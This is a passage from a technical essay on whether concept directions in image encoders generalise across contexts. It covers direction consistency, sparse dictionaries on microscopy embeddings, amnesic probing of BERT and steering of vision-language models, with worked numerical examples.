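Here α is the cosine between the steps, L is the length of the step in the new context, σ is the standard deviation of the new embeddings along the probe's direction, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. The formula assumes that the probe's scores are roughly normal and that the researcher moves the boundary to the midpoint between the two classes in the new context. If L is four times σ, the error is 2 per cent for α = 1, 16 per cent for α = 0.5 and 42 per cent for α = 0.1. For α = −0.6, the cosine in the cube and sphere example, the error is 88 per cent.

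### How to measure direction consistency

Sonthalia and colleagues measured such angles in 46 image encoders for ten concepts. Their contexts differ more from one another than the two drawing styles that Kutluozen and colleagues used for SVG-World. The step from two to three is shown in handwritten digits, raised fingers, rendered spheres and drawn dots, and the step from clean to dirty in carpets, kitchens, pools and rooms.

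Ideally, the two images in a pair would differ only in the concept, but a photograph of a dirty kitchen rarely has an otherwise identical clean counterpart. Sonthalia and colleagues therefore took equal numbers of clean and dirty kitchens and paired them one to one to minimize the total distance between paired embeddings. The step Δ for each pair is the second embedding minus the first.

Direction consistency is the average cosine between individual steps and an average step. Within one context S with n pairs, it is

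DC(S) = (1/n) Σₖ cos(Δₖ, v₋ₖ)

where v₋ₖ is the average of all steps except the k-th. Across contexts, the average step comes from S and the individual steps come from another context S′ with n′ pairs:

DC(S, S′) = (1/n′) Σₜ cos(Δ′ₜ, v_S)

Suppose three pairs of digits give the steps (4, 3), (4, −3) and (4, 0). The average of the last two is (4, −1.5), and its cosine with the first is 0.54. Comparing the second and third steps with the average of the other two in the same way gives 0.54 and 1, so consistency within digits is the mean of the three cosines, 0.69. Now suppose two pairs of finger images give the steps (3, 4) and (0, 5). Their cosine with each other is 0.8, but their cosines with the average digit step, (4, 0), are 0.6 and 0. Consistency is therefore 0.8 within fingers but only 0.3 from digits to fingers.

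For the random baseline, Sonthalia and colleagues kept the average step but replaced the matched pairs with random pairs from all the images for that concept. A random pair is equally likely to come in either order, so the expected cosine is zero. They used a one-sided t-test to check whether the matched pairs had higher cosines. With m contexts, they ran m² tests per encoder and concept and required a p-value below 0.05/m², which is about 0.003 for four contexts.

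The fragmentation score is the share of ordered pairs of different contexts that fail this test. Four contexts give 12 ordered pairs, so an encoder that fails on 8 of them has a score of 0.67.

### Results for ten concepts

Directions were detectable within a context in 99.1 per cent of 2,530 tests and across contexts in 52.2 per cent of 13,984 tests. The table gives the percentage of tests passed for each concept.

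| Concept | Images per value and context | Within a context (%) | Across contexts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog → horse | about 151 | 100.0 | 99.3 |
| Young → old | 74 | 100.0 | 94.6 |
| Foggy → sunny | 30 | 99.6 | 85.5 |
| Ancient → modern | 30 | 100.0 | 81.7 |
| Bright → dark | 30 | 99.5 | 77.2 |
| Ripe → unripe | 30 | 100.0 | 68.5 |
| Clean → dirty | 30 | 99.5 | 51.8 |
| Two → three | 100 | 100.0 | 46.9 |
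| Cooked → raw | 30 | 97.8 | 44.7 |
| Dry → wet | 30 | 97.8 | 18.3 |

The overall figure of 52.2 per cent gives more weight to concepts with many contexts. The unweighted average of the ten cross-context rates is about 67 per cent.

Sonthalia and colleagues attribute the differences to whether a concept has the same visible signs across contexts. A horse has much the same shape in a photograph and a sketch, and wrinkles indicate age on both faces and hands. Wetness has no such common sign, since a wet road shines while wet fur clumps. The number of images also matters, because the test on dogs and horses had about five times as many as the test on wetness and could detect weaker alignment. But the number of images can't be the whole explanation, since the step from foggy to sunny passed 85.5 per cent of its cross-context tests with the same 30 images.

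A probe trained and tested on kitchens would therefore probably succeed with almost any of these encoders. We could learn little from its success about whether the same direction works for carpets.

### Masked autoencoders compared with other encoders

Sonthalia and colleagues show detailed results on two concepts for one encoder of each main type. The table gives how many of the 12 ordered pairs of contexts passed the test, and the highest consistency among them.

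| Encoder | Two → three, passed | Highest | Clean → dirty, passed | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised vision transformer | 4 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 |
| DINOv3 | 6 | 0.12 | 5 | 0.21 |
| Masked autoencoder | 2 | 0.34 | 7 | 0.61 |
| CLIP | 12 | 0.29 | 11 | 0.25 |
| SigLIP | 12 | 0.54 | 11 | 0.28 |

For the step from two to three, the masked autoencoder's direction transferred only between dots and spheres, with a consistency of 0.30 one way and 0.34 the other. Within each of the four contexts, its consistency was between 0.52 and 0.67. Dots and spheres both gain a separate round object, so the shared direction may represent the area that round objects cover rather than number. No direction transferred to or from digits, where a 3 contains no more objects than a 2.

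Cleanliness transferred much more widely. Consistency between kitchens and rooms was 0.57 and 0.61, almost as high as within rooms (0.65) and within kitchens (0.69). Noise in individual steps lowers consistency both within and across contexts. Dividing the cross-context value by the value within the test context roughly removes this effect and estimates the cosine between the two average steps. The estimate is 0.88 for kitchens and rooms and 0.51 for dots and spheres. If the classes lie four standard deviations apart, the formula of Yang and colleagues gives errors of about 4 and 15 per cent, respectively. For the supervised model's passing result between fingers and dots, the same calculation gives a cosine below 0.1 and an error of about 45 per cent.

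The masked autoencoder's direction for pools passed the test on carpets, kitchens and rooms, but the directions for those three all failed on pools. The cosine between two average steps is the same in either order, so the similarity itself can't differ between the two tests. The results may differ because the masked autoencoder's embeddings vary mostly along a few directions. Random pairs would then often have large positive or negative cosines, which would make a real alignment harder to detect. For the same reason, a consistency of 0.61 in the masked autoencoder may not be stronger evidence of a shared concept than 0.25 in CLIP.

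The study includes only three masked autoencoders. It groups them with four versions of BEiT and its successor, but these had been fine-tuned on object labels, so the group's results are weak evidence about the effect of masking alone.

Yang and colleagues offer a theoretical reason why reconstruction might not produce shared directions. They analysed a simplified linear network trained on images with two binary concepts, such as shape and colour. Let ν be the variance due to the interaction between the concepts, divided by the variance due to shape alone. The cosine between the shape steps for red and blue objects is then (1 − ν)/(1 + ν). For inputs with ratio νₓ and training targets with ratio ν_y, the cosine at the end of training is

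α = (1 − √(νₓν_y)) / (1 + √(νₓν_y))

If the targets are separate labels for shape and colour, ν_y is 0 and α is 1. If the network has to reproduce its input, ν_y equals νₓ and α equals the cosine in the pixels, which is only 0.33 for νₓ = 0.5. Masking and nonlinear layers could change this result. The results from the supervised encoders don't contradict it, because their labels named objects, not numbers or degrees of cleanliness.

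Real networks can still align the steps more closely. Yang and colleagues compared shape steps between colours in the Large DINOv3 model, using the 3D Shapes images, and found that alignment increased through the layers.

### Directions as probes in new contexts

Sonthalia and colleagues also used each context's average step as a probe in other contexts. They placed the boundary at the average of ten images from the new context, five for each value. Encoders with higher average consistency across contexts tended to classify more accurately. The rank correlation between consistency and accuracy (Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated) was 0.77 for two to three, 0.66 for clean to dirty and 0.53 for foggy to sunny. This supports using direction consistency to measure transfer, although placing the boundary required labelled images from the new context.

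Encoders that were more consistent within contexts were also more consistent across them, with τ between 0.38 and 0.89 for the ten concepts. Sonthalia and colleagues suggest that stronger encoders are converging on directions that don't depend on context. But part of this correlation follows from how the measures are defined. Suppose two encoders both have a cosine of 0.5 between their average steps in different contexts, but one has a consistency of 0.4 within contexts and the other 0.8. Their consistency across contexts would be about 0.2 and 0.4, even though their directions are equally well aligned.

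### Approximate pairs and weak alignment

The matching relies on the embeddings under study. If an encoder places a dirty kitchen near a clean one because the photographs have similar lighting, the images may still differ in furniture, viewpoint and much else, and the step between them will include those differences. If dirty kitchens in the data set tend to be smaller, for example, the average step will include size.

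Matching can also make steps within a context look more consistent than they are. The average step equals the difference between the two groups' average embeddings, whichever images the researcher pairs, so matching shortens the individual steps without changing the average step. Suppose each group contains 30 random images of the same kind, so there is no concept to find. If matching halves the average squared length of the steps, the expected consistency is about 0.13 instead of 0. Leaving out one pair at a time doesn't prevent this, because the matching used all the images. The baseline doesn't correct for it either, because it uses unmatched pairs. This effect could explain some weak results within contexts, but not values of 0.5 or more.

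Weak alignment can also pass the test across contexts. The supervised model passed four times for two to three with consistencies of only 0.03 to 0.05. Two unrelated directions have a slightly positive cosine about half the time, and a one-sided test would detect it with enough images. But 30 images may be too few to detect a moderate alignment. The fragmentation score therefore depends on the sample size as well as the encoder.

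For transformers, Sonthalia and colleagues used only the class token. Pooling affects what a probe can recover from a masked autoencoder, so the average of the patch tokens might give different results.

### What generalising to new combinations requires

A shared direction isn't always enough for a probe to work on a new combination of concepts. In this example, size and shape both compose additively:

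| | Small | Big |
|---|---|---|
| Cube | (0, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Sphere | (3, 4) | (5, 4) |

Making either shape bigger adds (2, 0) to its embedding, so direction consistency for size is 1. The rule 4x − 3y > 4, where x and y are the two numbers in the embedding, identifies all the big objects. A probe that maximises the gap between the classes finds this rule if it is trained on both cubes and the small sphere. If it is trained on both cubes and the big sphere, it puts the boundary at x = 1 and classifies the small sphere as big.

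The error arises because the step from cube to sphere, (3, 4), has a component along the size step. If it were (0, 4), any three of the objects would give the boundary x = 1, and the fourth would be on the correct side. Sonthalia and colleagues' method would avoid the error here by moving the boundary midway between the spheres.

Uselis and colleagues proved a general result of this kind. They considered k concepts with two values each and one embedding per combination, and imposed three requirements. Linear probes must be able to classify every combination. Probes trained on a permitted subset must correctly classify all the other combinations. Every permitted subset must also lead to the same predicted probabilities at every point in the embedding space. A permitted subset can be either any set of 2ᵏ⁻¹ + 1 combinations, which is just over half, or one starting combination and the k others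 that differ from it in a single concept. For three concepts, these subsets contain five and four of the eight combinations, respectively.

These requirements imply that each embedding is a sum of vectors, one per concept, and that changing one concept moves the embedding at right angles to the movement from changing any other. The proof uses the fact that when gradient descent minimises cross-entropy on separable classes, the probe's direction approaches that of the boundary with the largest margin between the classes.

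In the smallest kind of subset, only one combination has the other value of a given concept, so its embedding must lie exactly on the edge of the gap. Choosing a different starting combination puts a different embedding on the edge, but the third requirement keeps the probe the same. The concept's score can therefore take only two values, whatever the other concepts are. The geometry of the largest gap then implies that changing the concept always moves the embedding by the same vector, parallel to the probe's weights. Changing another concept leaves the score unchanged, so it must move the embedding at right angles to those weights.

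Conversely, additive composition with steps at right angles is sufficient for this kind of generalisation. But the theorem does not apply to a probe just because it scores well on one held-out set. The theorem's third requirement is very strict, and Uselis and colleagues suggest replacing it with an approximate version in future work.

The theorem implies almost nothing about the embedding when the probe is trained and tested only on cubes. Shape never varies, so we can't tell from the score whether the size step is the same for spheres or whether it overlaps with the shape step.

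### Two toy geometries

Uselis and colleagues also describe two idealised embeddings on which a linear probe has perfect accuracy. In the first, all values of a concept lie along one line, the lines for different concepts are at right angles, and the embeddings form a regular grid. Each concept needs one dimension however many values it has, so three concepts with ten values each need only three dimensions.

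An encoder needs at least as many dimensions as there are concepts for one linear probe per concept to classify every combination correctly. For example, three binary concepts have eight combinations, but three straight lines divide a plane into at most seven regions, so at least one combination would have no region of its own.

In the second geometry, the scores are on-off: the probe for each value gives one fixed score when that value is present and a lower fixed score when any other value of the same concept is present. With k concepts and n values each, this needs at least 1 + k(n − 1) dimensions, or 28 for three concepts with ten values. An embedding of length 1,024 could hold 113 such ten-value concepts, compared with 1,024 in the grid.

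Suppose the concept is an object's position from 1 to 10, and the true position is 5. In the grid, a probe based on the nearest average embedding scores positions 4 and 6 almost as high as 5, and position 1 much lower. In the on-off geometry, the same kind of probe gives all nine wrong positions the same score. Both probes are always right, so we can't tell from accuracy whether the encoder represents positions in order along a line or as ten separate categories. Moving from 2 to 3 shifts the embedding in the same direction as moving from 3 to 4 in the grid, but not in the on-off geometry.

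### Angles between concepts in real encoders

To compare real encoders with the theory, Uselis and colleagues used the same models and images as in their test of additive structure. They averaged the embeddings of all images that share a concept value, which gives one vector per value. Vectors for different concepts were nearly perpendicular in the trained models, with an average absolute cosine of about 0.09 to 0.12, compared with 0.32 in an untrained network. For different values of the same concept, the average was about 0.53 to 0.55 in the trained models.

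The vectors for ordered concepts, such as size and position, also varied along only a few dimensions. In one CLIP-type model, one dimension accounted for at least 95 per cent of the variance among six sizes, and four dimensions did so for ten vertical positions. These results are closer to the grid than to the on-off pattern.

The contrast was weaker on images captioned with an adjective and a noun. For the Large CLIP model, the average was 0.10 between two nouns, 0.14 between two adjectives, and 0.07 between a noun and an adjective. For an untrained network, all three averages were 0.49.

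These averages combine many contexts, so they could hide the fragmentation that Sonthalia and colleagues found. If the size step pointed one way for squares and another for hearts, the average would lie in between. The additive scores are more informative here, because they fall when steps vary with context. Scores of 0.4 to 0.6 indicate that the trained encoders only partly meet the conditions of the theorem. Uselis and colleagues did not test masked autoencoders.

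Neither study includes microscopy images. Treis and colleagues compared whole embeddings in their batch tests, so those tests don't show whether a perturbation shifts embeddings in the same direction in a new batch.

Direction consistency would be fairly easy to measure for gene knockouts, because most experiments include untreated wells. A researcher could subtract the average untreated embedding from the average knockout embedding within each batch, then compare the directions of these differences across batches or cell types. If a batch effect adds the same vector to every well in a batch, the subtraction removes it. Plate position and cell density could still make the directions agree, so this test needs the same controls for them as a probe does.

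## Sparse dictionaries and interventions

Researchers choose a concept before they fit a linear probe, and they use labels to find whatever combination of coordinates predicts it. If a search without labels finds the same direction, that direction is more likely to be part of the embedding's structure. Neither result shows that the model uses the direction. Researchers can test that only by intervening on the embedding.

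### Learning a dictionary from microscopy embeddings

Donhauser and colleagues ran such a search on the two masked autoencoders that they had probed. They approximated each embedding x as a sum of a few directions from a long list, called a sparse dictionary:

x ≈ b + z₁w₁ + z₂w₂ + … + z_M w_M,  with M = 8,192

The vectors w₁ to w_M are the directions, b is a constant, and the coefficients z₁ to z_M are the image's features. At most 100 features are active (nonzero) in any image. The dictionary has about five times as many directions as the larger model's embedding has dimensions, so it has room for concepts in superposition.

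A dictionary that minimises squared error would normally use most of its directions to represent the largest differences between cells. Many of these differences, such as changes during cell division, occur in every experiment. Donhauser and colleagues therefore measured how the embeddings of untreated cells vary and rescaled the space so that this variation is the same size in every direction, a step called whitening. Suppose untreated cells have a standard deviation of 10 along one direction and 0.5 along another, and a knockout shifts the embedding by 2 along the second. After whitening, both standard deviations are 1 and the shift is 4. The method doesn't use the names of the perturbations, but it isn't entirely unsupervised, because it requires knowing which cells were untreated.

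They then scaled each embedding to length 1 and found its features with a batched version of an algorithm called matching pursuit:

1. Start with the embedding minus b as the remainder.
2. Choose the five directions that have the largest dot products with the remainder.
3. Use least squares to find the coefficients that bring the sum of these five directions closest to the remainder.
4. Subtract this sum from the remainder and return to step 2, for 20 rounds in total.

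Choosing one direction per round helps when directions overlap. Suppose the directions are (1, 0, 0), (0.8, 0, 0.6) and (0, 1, 0), and the embedding is (4, 1, 0). The dot products are 4, 3.2 and 1. If the algorithm chose two directions at once, it would choose the first two, and their closest combination to the embedding is (4, 0, 0). If it chooses one per round, it first subtracts (4, 0, 0), which leaves (0, 1, 0). This remainder has a dot product of 0 with the second direction and 1 with the third, so the next round chooses the third and reproduces the embedding exactly.

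To learn the dictionary, Donhauser and colleagues kept the features fixed and adjusted the directions and b by gradient descent to reduce the squared error. They alternated between the two steps for 300,000 batches of image crops. Every 100 updates, they looked for pairs of directions with a cosine above 0.9 and replaced one of each pair with a random direction.

The usual alternative is a sparse autoencoder, which computes all the features in one step with a trained linear map and keeps the largest ones. With whitening, 8,026 of its 8,192 features were almost never active on these data, compared with 341 for the matching-pursuit method.

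### Which labels the features match

Donhauser and colleagues compared the features with labels using a score they call selectivity, which differs from Hewitt and Liang's measure of the same name. A feature's average selectivity for a label is the share of images with that label in which the feature is active, minus the share of all other images in which it is active. A feature that is active in 30 per cent of images of one cell type and in 5 per cent of the rest has an average selectivity of 0.25.

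The table gives the number of features with an average selectivity above 0.2 for at least one label, next to the accuracy of the linear probe on the same task.

| Task | Classes | Probe accuracy (%) | Selective features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell type | 23 | 97.2 | 455 |
| Experimental batch | 272 | 87.8 | 77 |
| siRNA perturbation | 1,138 | 51.6 | 141 |
| CRISPR knockout | 5 | 94.6 | 2 |
| Functional gene group | 39 | 32.1 | 37 |

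At a stricter threshold, 73 features remained for cell type, 11 for batch and none for the three genetic tasks. A search without labels can therefore find directions that closely match cell types, but its matches with genetic perturbations are looser. It also finds batch effects, so a direction found without labels isn't necessarily biologically meaningful.

The knockout task has a high probe score but only two selective features. This may be because selectivity is measured on one crop from the centre of each image, while the probe uses an average over 36 crops. Suppose a feature is active in 30 per cent of crops from one knockout and 15 per cent of crops from other knockouts. Its selectivity is only 0.15, but a well with that knockout averages about 11 active crops, while other wells average about 5. If the crops were independent, counting the active ones would classify about 86 per cent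 of wells correctly. A probe can also combine hundreds of weakly informative features that would each fall below the selectivity threshold.

A feature can have high average selectivity without being specific to one perturbation. If a feature were always active for ten of the 1,138 siRNAs and never for the rest, its average selectivity for each of the ten would be 0.99. Donhauser and colleagues also report a stricter version, which subtracts the highest share for any single other label. It would be zero for all ten siRNAs, so it helps distinguish a shared effect, such as cell death, from the effect of one gene.

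With so many features and labels, some matches could also be luck. With about 71 images per siRNA, a feature that is active in half of all images, regardless of treatment, would have more than a one-in-three chance of exceeding 0.2 for at least one siRNA. For a feature that is active in 1 per cent of images, the chance is negligible. At most 100 of the 8,192 features are active at once, so most must be active in closer to 1 per cent of images than to half, and luck probably explains few of the 141 matches. Donhauser and colleagues did not learn a dictionary from an untrained encoder, so their counts don't show how many of the selective features depend on the encoder's training.

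### Hand-made features and single cells

To compare the dictionary with expert knowledge, Donhauser and colleagues computed the selectivity of 964 CellProfiler features on some of the siRNA images. They counted a feature as active when its value was unusually high or low, with cut-offs that made about 100 features active per image. For each perturbation, they took the highest selectivity from each method. The dictionary's scores were almost as high as CellProfiler's, and the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.71.

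They interpret the correlation as a sign that the dictionary captures patterns similar to those CellProfiler measures. But the correlation could also arise if some siRNAs have stronger effects than others. A toxic siRNA is easy to detect from brightness, cell shape or cell density, so two methods that measured different properties could still agree on which siRNAs are easy to detect.

Individual images provide more direct evidence. Donhauser and colleagues examined a feature that matched knockouts of genes for adherens junctions, which hold neighbouring cells together. They made heatmaps of five images from the cosine similarity between the feature's direction and each patch token, then compared them with an expert's judgement of each cell. The heatmaps were dark over 27 of the 31 cells that the expert judged to look untreated and bright over all 93 judged to be affected, matching the expert's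 judgement for 120 of 124 cells.

The direction came from averages over whole crops, so nothing in its training distinguished one cell from another. That makes the agreement impressive, although these five images were among the eight that matched the feature best. The heatmaps also suggest that the feature partly measures exposed background, which would make it sensitive to cell density. A probe's accuracy would not show this. Affected cells aligned with the direction about as well as the empty background did, and the brightest areas formed rings around the affected cells, where untreated cells would have spread out. For two other genes, PLK-1 and TMED-2, the best-aligned patches were also in areas without cells.

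### What the reconstructed embeddings lose

If the dictionary captured everything a probe can use, a probe trained on the reconstructed embeddings would be as accurate as one trained on the originals. Donhauser and colleagues found that accuracy was almost as high with the reconstructions for cell types, batches and the five strong knockouts. For siRNAs and gene groups, it was substantially lower, though much of it remained.

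They give three possible reasons: the dictionary method may be inadequate, the encoders may be too small, or the encoders may not represent subtle changes linearly. The method is a plausible cause because it minimises squared error. In an embedding of length 1, a shift of length 0.1 accounts for only 1 per cent of the squared length, so leaving it out adds very little error. The results also depended on the method's details. Accuracy dropped clearly without whitening, and allowing more active features helped, though less than whitening did.

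There is also some evidence for the second reason, since the larger encoder did better than the smaller one on both difficult tasks. But its original embeddings also gave better probe results, so the improvement doesn't show that a larger encoder would eliminate the loss.

The third reason depends on what "linearly" means. The lost information was linearly decodable, since a linear probe had already decoded it from the original embeddings. But the encoder might still lack a fixed direction for each subtle change, as it does for size in the "separable only" arrangement of cubes and spheres. There, a dictionary would need a separate size direction for each shape, and it could run out of directions if a change looked different in every context. The loss could therefore come from concepts that a probe decodes accurately but that have no common direction, or equally from the limits of the method.

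A more general objection to checking probes with dictionaries is that a dictionary's directions may not be the encoder's own. If a knockout always makes cells rounder and exposes more background, one direction for the combination reconstructs the embeddings as well as two separate directions would, with fewer active features. Even if every concept had its own direction, the dictionary might miss some. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) describes sparse autoencoders as linear probes without known labels, and notes that they are not guaranteed to find every feature. In simulations by Barin-Pacela and colleagues, sparse coding was less accurate with learned directions than with the true ones.

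A concept can also be spread over several features, so *SCALE* (2026), which learned a dictionary of 12,288 features from an encoder for tumour tissue, represents each concept by a pattern of features. Failing to find a single matching feature is therefore weak evidence against a concept. A clear match, such as those for cell types, is good evidence that the concept's direction is prominent enough to be found without labels.

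### Removing what a probe reads

The idea of testing use by removal comes from Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*. They reasoned that if a model uses a property for its task, erasing the property from its internal vectors should make the model worse at the task. If a probe reads the property along the weight vector w, the simplest way to erase it is to remove the part of each vector e that lies along w:

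e′ = e − (w·e / w·w) w

Now w·e′ is 0 for every input, so this probe can no longer separate the classes. Another probe might still separate them using different coordinates. Elazar and colleagues therefore trained a new probe on the edited vectors, removed its directions too, and repeated this until no linear probe did better than always guessing the most common class.

They tested BERT, a language model trained to predict hidden words, and removed six grammatical properties from its last layer. Before the removal, BERT predicted about 94 per cent of words correctly when they were not hidden. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

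| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Most common class (%) | Directions removed | Words correct, random removal (%) | Words correct, property removed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 11.4 | 738 | 12.3 | 7.1 |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5 | 13.2 | 585 | 56.5 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3 | 31.8 | 264 | 89.7 | 61.9 |
| Type of name | 93.5 | 86.1 | 133 | 92.6 | 83.1 |
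| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 36 | 93.8 | 94.2 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 22 | 93.9 | 94.3 |

Phrase boundaries are the clearest case of information that a probe can decode but the model does not use. Probes predicted them far better than always guessing the most common class would, yet removing them slightly improved BERT's word prediction. Removing coarse parts of speech did much more damage than removing random directions, so BERT probably relied on parts of speech. The result for grammatical relations is hard to interpret because the procedure removed 738 of the vector's 768 dimensions, and removing random directions was almost as harmful.

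Elazar and colleagues found almost no correlation between probe accuracy and the damage from removal. However, removing more directions always did more damage, and the number removed ranged from 22 to 738 across the six properties. The rank correlation between probe accuracy and the damage beyond that of random removal is about 0.6. Six properties are too few to establish whether models generally make more use of properties with higher probe accuracy, but the results for phrase boundaries show that high accuracy doesn't guarantee use.

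Elazar and colleagues point out that BERT might have used phrase boundaries in earlier layers. The result also depends on the input. When they hid the word to be predicted, as in BERT's training, removing phrase-boundary information reduced accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 points, compared with 0.3 and 0.4 for random removal. The same issue applies to masked autoencoders, because researchers usually probe them on complete images, but the decoder learned from encodings of a quarter of the patches.

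### Steering a model that describes images

Researchers can also add a concept instead of removing it, which is called steering. They shift the vector e along a concept direction v by an amount α, so that e′ = e + αv, and check whether the output changes as expected.

In *Line of Sight*, Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025) steered LLaVA-Next, a vision-language model. Its image encoder, CLIP, passes patch tokens to a language model, which answers questions about the image. Before steering it, the researchers fitted linear probes for the 1,000 ImageNet classes to the average image token at different layers of the language model. The probes did about as well as probes on encoders built for image recognition.

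Rajaram and colleagues intervened by adding the difference between the average vectors of two randomly chosen classes to every image token. The model's descriptions changed in sensible ways. When they steered a photograph of hay bales on a farm towards "pizza", the model described a picnic, which kept the outdoor setting. As they increased the strength of another vector, the description changed from a live chicken to a roast chicken and then to a pizza. Directions taken from the class names did no better than random directions, so the direction has to come from images.

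Steering worked best in early layers and weakened in later ones. Rajaram and colleagues also set all the image tokens to zero at one layer at a time. This ruined the descriptions in early layers but had a negligible effect on their coherence after layer 12. The coherence score measures whether the text is well formed, so a fluent description of the wrong object could still score well. Still, this result and the weaker steering together suggest that the model has moved the visual information into its text tokens by then. A linear probe can still decode the class from the image tokens even though they have little further influence, so a high probe score in a late layer would be misleading evidence that the model uses that information.

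Rajaram and colleagues also trained sparse autoencoders on the same layers and approximated the steering vectors using dictionary directions. A combination of about 20 directions steered the model roughly as well as the original vector. The dictionary therefore contained the class information in combinations of directions rather than in one direction per class.

Interventions can also act on the image encoder's output. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that raising a single feature of CLIP's tokens can make a language model describe a panda that isn't in the picture. The effect depends on the encoder. *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) changed only the patches that showed a particular object. This worked well with DINOv2, worked less consistently with I-JEPA, a model that learns to predict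 the embeddings of hidden regions, and often had no effect with CLIP. All these experiments measure the language model's text, so they test what a language model can do with the embedding, not what the encoder needs for its own training task.

### When the model's answer is worse than the probe's

In *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) compared probe accuracy with the answers of six small vision-language models. They used a driving simulator to make sets of images that differ in only one respect, such as which of a truck's indicator lights is on. This removes most of the correlated features that complicate probing on ordinary photographs. They trained one probe per question on the final layer, using the vector from which the model generates its answer, and tested each probe on images from a simulated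 town not in the training set.

The table gives results for three of the models with the object at the closest distance tested. Each cell shows the probe's accuracy, then the accuracy of the model's answers, in per cent. Chance is 20 per cent for the two counting tasks and 50 per cent for the rest.

| Question | InternVL3.5 | Qwen3-VL | DriveFusionQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a pedestrian? | 94.8 / 87.0 | 95.7 / 94.0 | 100.0 / 100.0 |
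| How many pedestrians? | 84.6 / 75.8 | 88.2 / 78.3 | 82.2 / 83.4 |
| How many traffic barrels? | 96.1 / 74.2 | 97.6 / 88.0 | 96.9 / 82.3 |
| Which indicator light is on? | 99.9 / 50.0 | 99.9 / 100.0 | 89.2 / 50.0 |
| Which side is the pedestrian on? | 97.9 / 98.0 | 100.0 / 100.0 | 99.0 / 63.0 |
| Which way is the pedestrian walking? | 63.0 / 53.0 | 60.5 / 45.0 | 66.6 / 50.0 |
| Which way is the bicycle moving? | 79.0 / 50.0 | 75.0 / 40.0 | 79.4 / 50.0 |

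Probes on InternVL3.5 and Qwen3-VL identified the indicator light equally well, but one model answered at chance level and the other was always right. Theodoridis and colleagues call a wrong answer a "cognitive failure" if the probe can recover the information, and a "perceptual failure" if it can't. Errors about the pedestrian's walking direction are mostly perceptual failures, since the probes did little better than chance. A low probe score at the final layer is more informative than one at an earlier layer, because only a linear map remains between the final layer and the model's choice of word.

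The comparison somewhat favours the probe, which learned each question from about 400 labelled images per answer, while the model had no such training. The model's score also depends on how the researchers obtain its answer. When they didn't list the possible answers in the question and instead compared the probabilities of the answer words, Qwen3-VL's accuracy on the indicator light fell from 100 to 52 per cent. Part of the gap may arise because the model divides its probability among similar words, such as variants of "two". The test used only 50 images per class, which makes differences of a few points unreliable but can't explain a gap of 50 points.

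In most models, a probe on the average patch token from the image encoder's last layer identified the indicator light only slightly more often than chance. Probes given separate averages for the left and right parts of the image did much better with some encoders. The information then became easy to read from the language model's middle layers. The language model must therefore have computed the answer from where the light appeared in the image, so the score of 99.9 per cent at the end is weak evidence of how the encoder represented it.

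Theodoridis and colleagues also used the probes' weights to steer the models' descriptions. They tried five strengths per image and counted a success if any of them changed the concept as intended and left the rest of the description accurate. They excluded images whose original description didn't mention the concept. Steering could almost always add or remove a pedestrian, and it changed the indicator light in InternVL3.5's descriptions in 26 of 31 cases. The direction could therefore influence what InternVL3.5 wrote, although the model had answered the direct question at chance level. However, the shift may be larger than any difference between real images, and the study didn't test random directions for comparison.

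Steering can also fail when a model does use the information. DriveFusionQA counted pedestrians correctly in 83.4 per cent of images, so it must have used some information about their number. But steering it from one pedestrian to two along the probe's direction succeeded in only 3 of 38 cases. The model often gave a stock answer about driving slowly, which may have hidden the effect, and Theodoridis and colleagues didn't search for the best layer. The probe's weights may also be the wrong direction to steer along, since they can differ from the direction in which activations change when the concept changes.

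### Testing a masked autoencoder with its own decoder

A masked autoencoder outputs a reconstructed image, so researchers could test interventions on its embeddings without a language model. As of early December 2026, no published study seems to have shifted an encoder's embeddings along a concept direction and checked how the image reconstructed by the model's own decoder changed. The results from vision-language models are not a substitute for this test.

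The closest experiment is in *From Activation to Intervention*, where Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) edited the embeddings of DINOv3 and SigLIP 2. They learned a sparse dictionary for the patch tokens, then strengthened or weakened one feature in the patches where it was most active. A separately trained decoder turned the edited tokens back into an image. For one feature, the photographs that activated it most strongly all showed birds with pale tails, but it was unclear from them whether the feature stood for colour, posture or flight. Strengthening it made the tail whiter and left the rest of the bird much the same.

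The edits didn't always work. When Gu and colleagues edited single patch features, the measured feature changed in the intended direction in 64.4 per cent of cases, compared with about half expected by chance. When they changed class-token features indirectly, by editing many patch features together, the figure was 87.0 per cent. Even a reliable edit would show only how the added decoder interprets the tokens. DINOv3 isn't trained to reconstruct pixels, so the decoded image isn't evidence of what the model uses.

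A masked autoencoder's decoder is trained together with its encoder. A researcher could hide 75 per cent of the patches, shift the tokens of the visible ones along the direction for an adherens-junction knockout, and see whether the decoder fills the hidden patches with rounder, more isolated cells. Shifts of the same length in random directions would serve as a control. The shift should be no larger than the usual difference between treated and untreated wells, so that the result reflects differences the model encounters. The researcher could also remove the direction and test whether reconstruction error rises more than it does after removing a random direction.

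The effect of an edit would depend heavily on where the researcher makes it. In MAE-G, most of the easily readable information about genetic perturbations lies in the null-space component, the part of the encoder's output that the decoder doesn't receive. If a concept's step lies entirely within that component, a shift of any size at the encoder's output would leave every pixel unchanged.

The edit would therefore have to come earlier, for example at block 33, so that the remaining 15 blocks could carry its effect into the part the decoder receives. Donhauser and colleagues found that the decoder can produce a rough image from the tokens of intermediate blocks, so a researcher could follow the effect from block to block. If the reconstructed cells changed as expected, the later blocks must be using the direction. If they didn't, the direction might be a by-product of other processing, or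 the researcher might have chosen the wrong direction or layer, as may have happened with DriveFusionQA.
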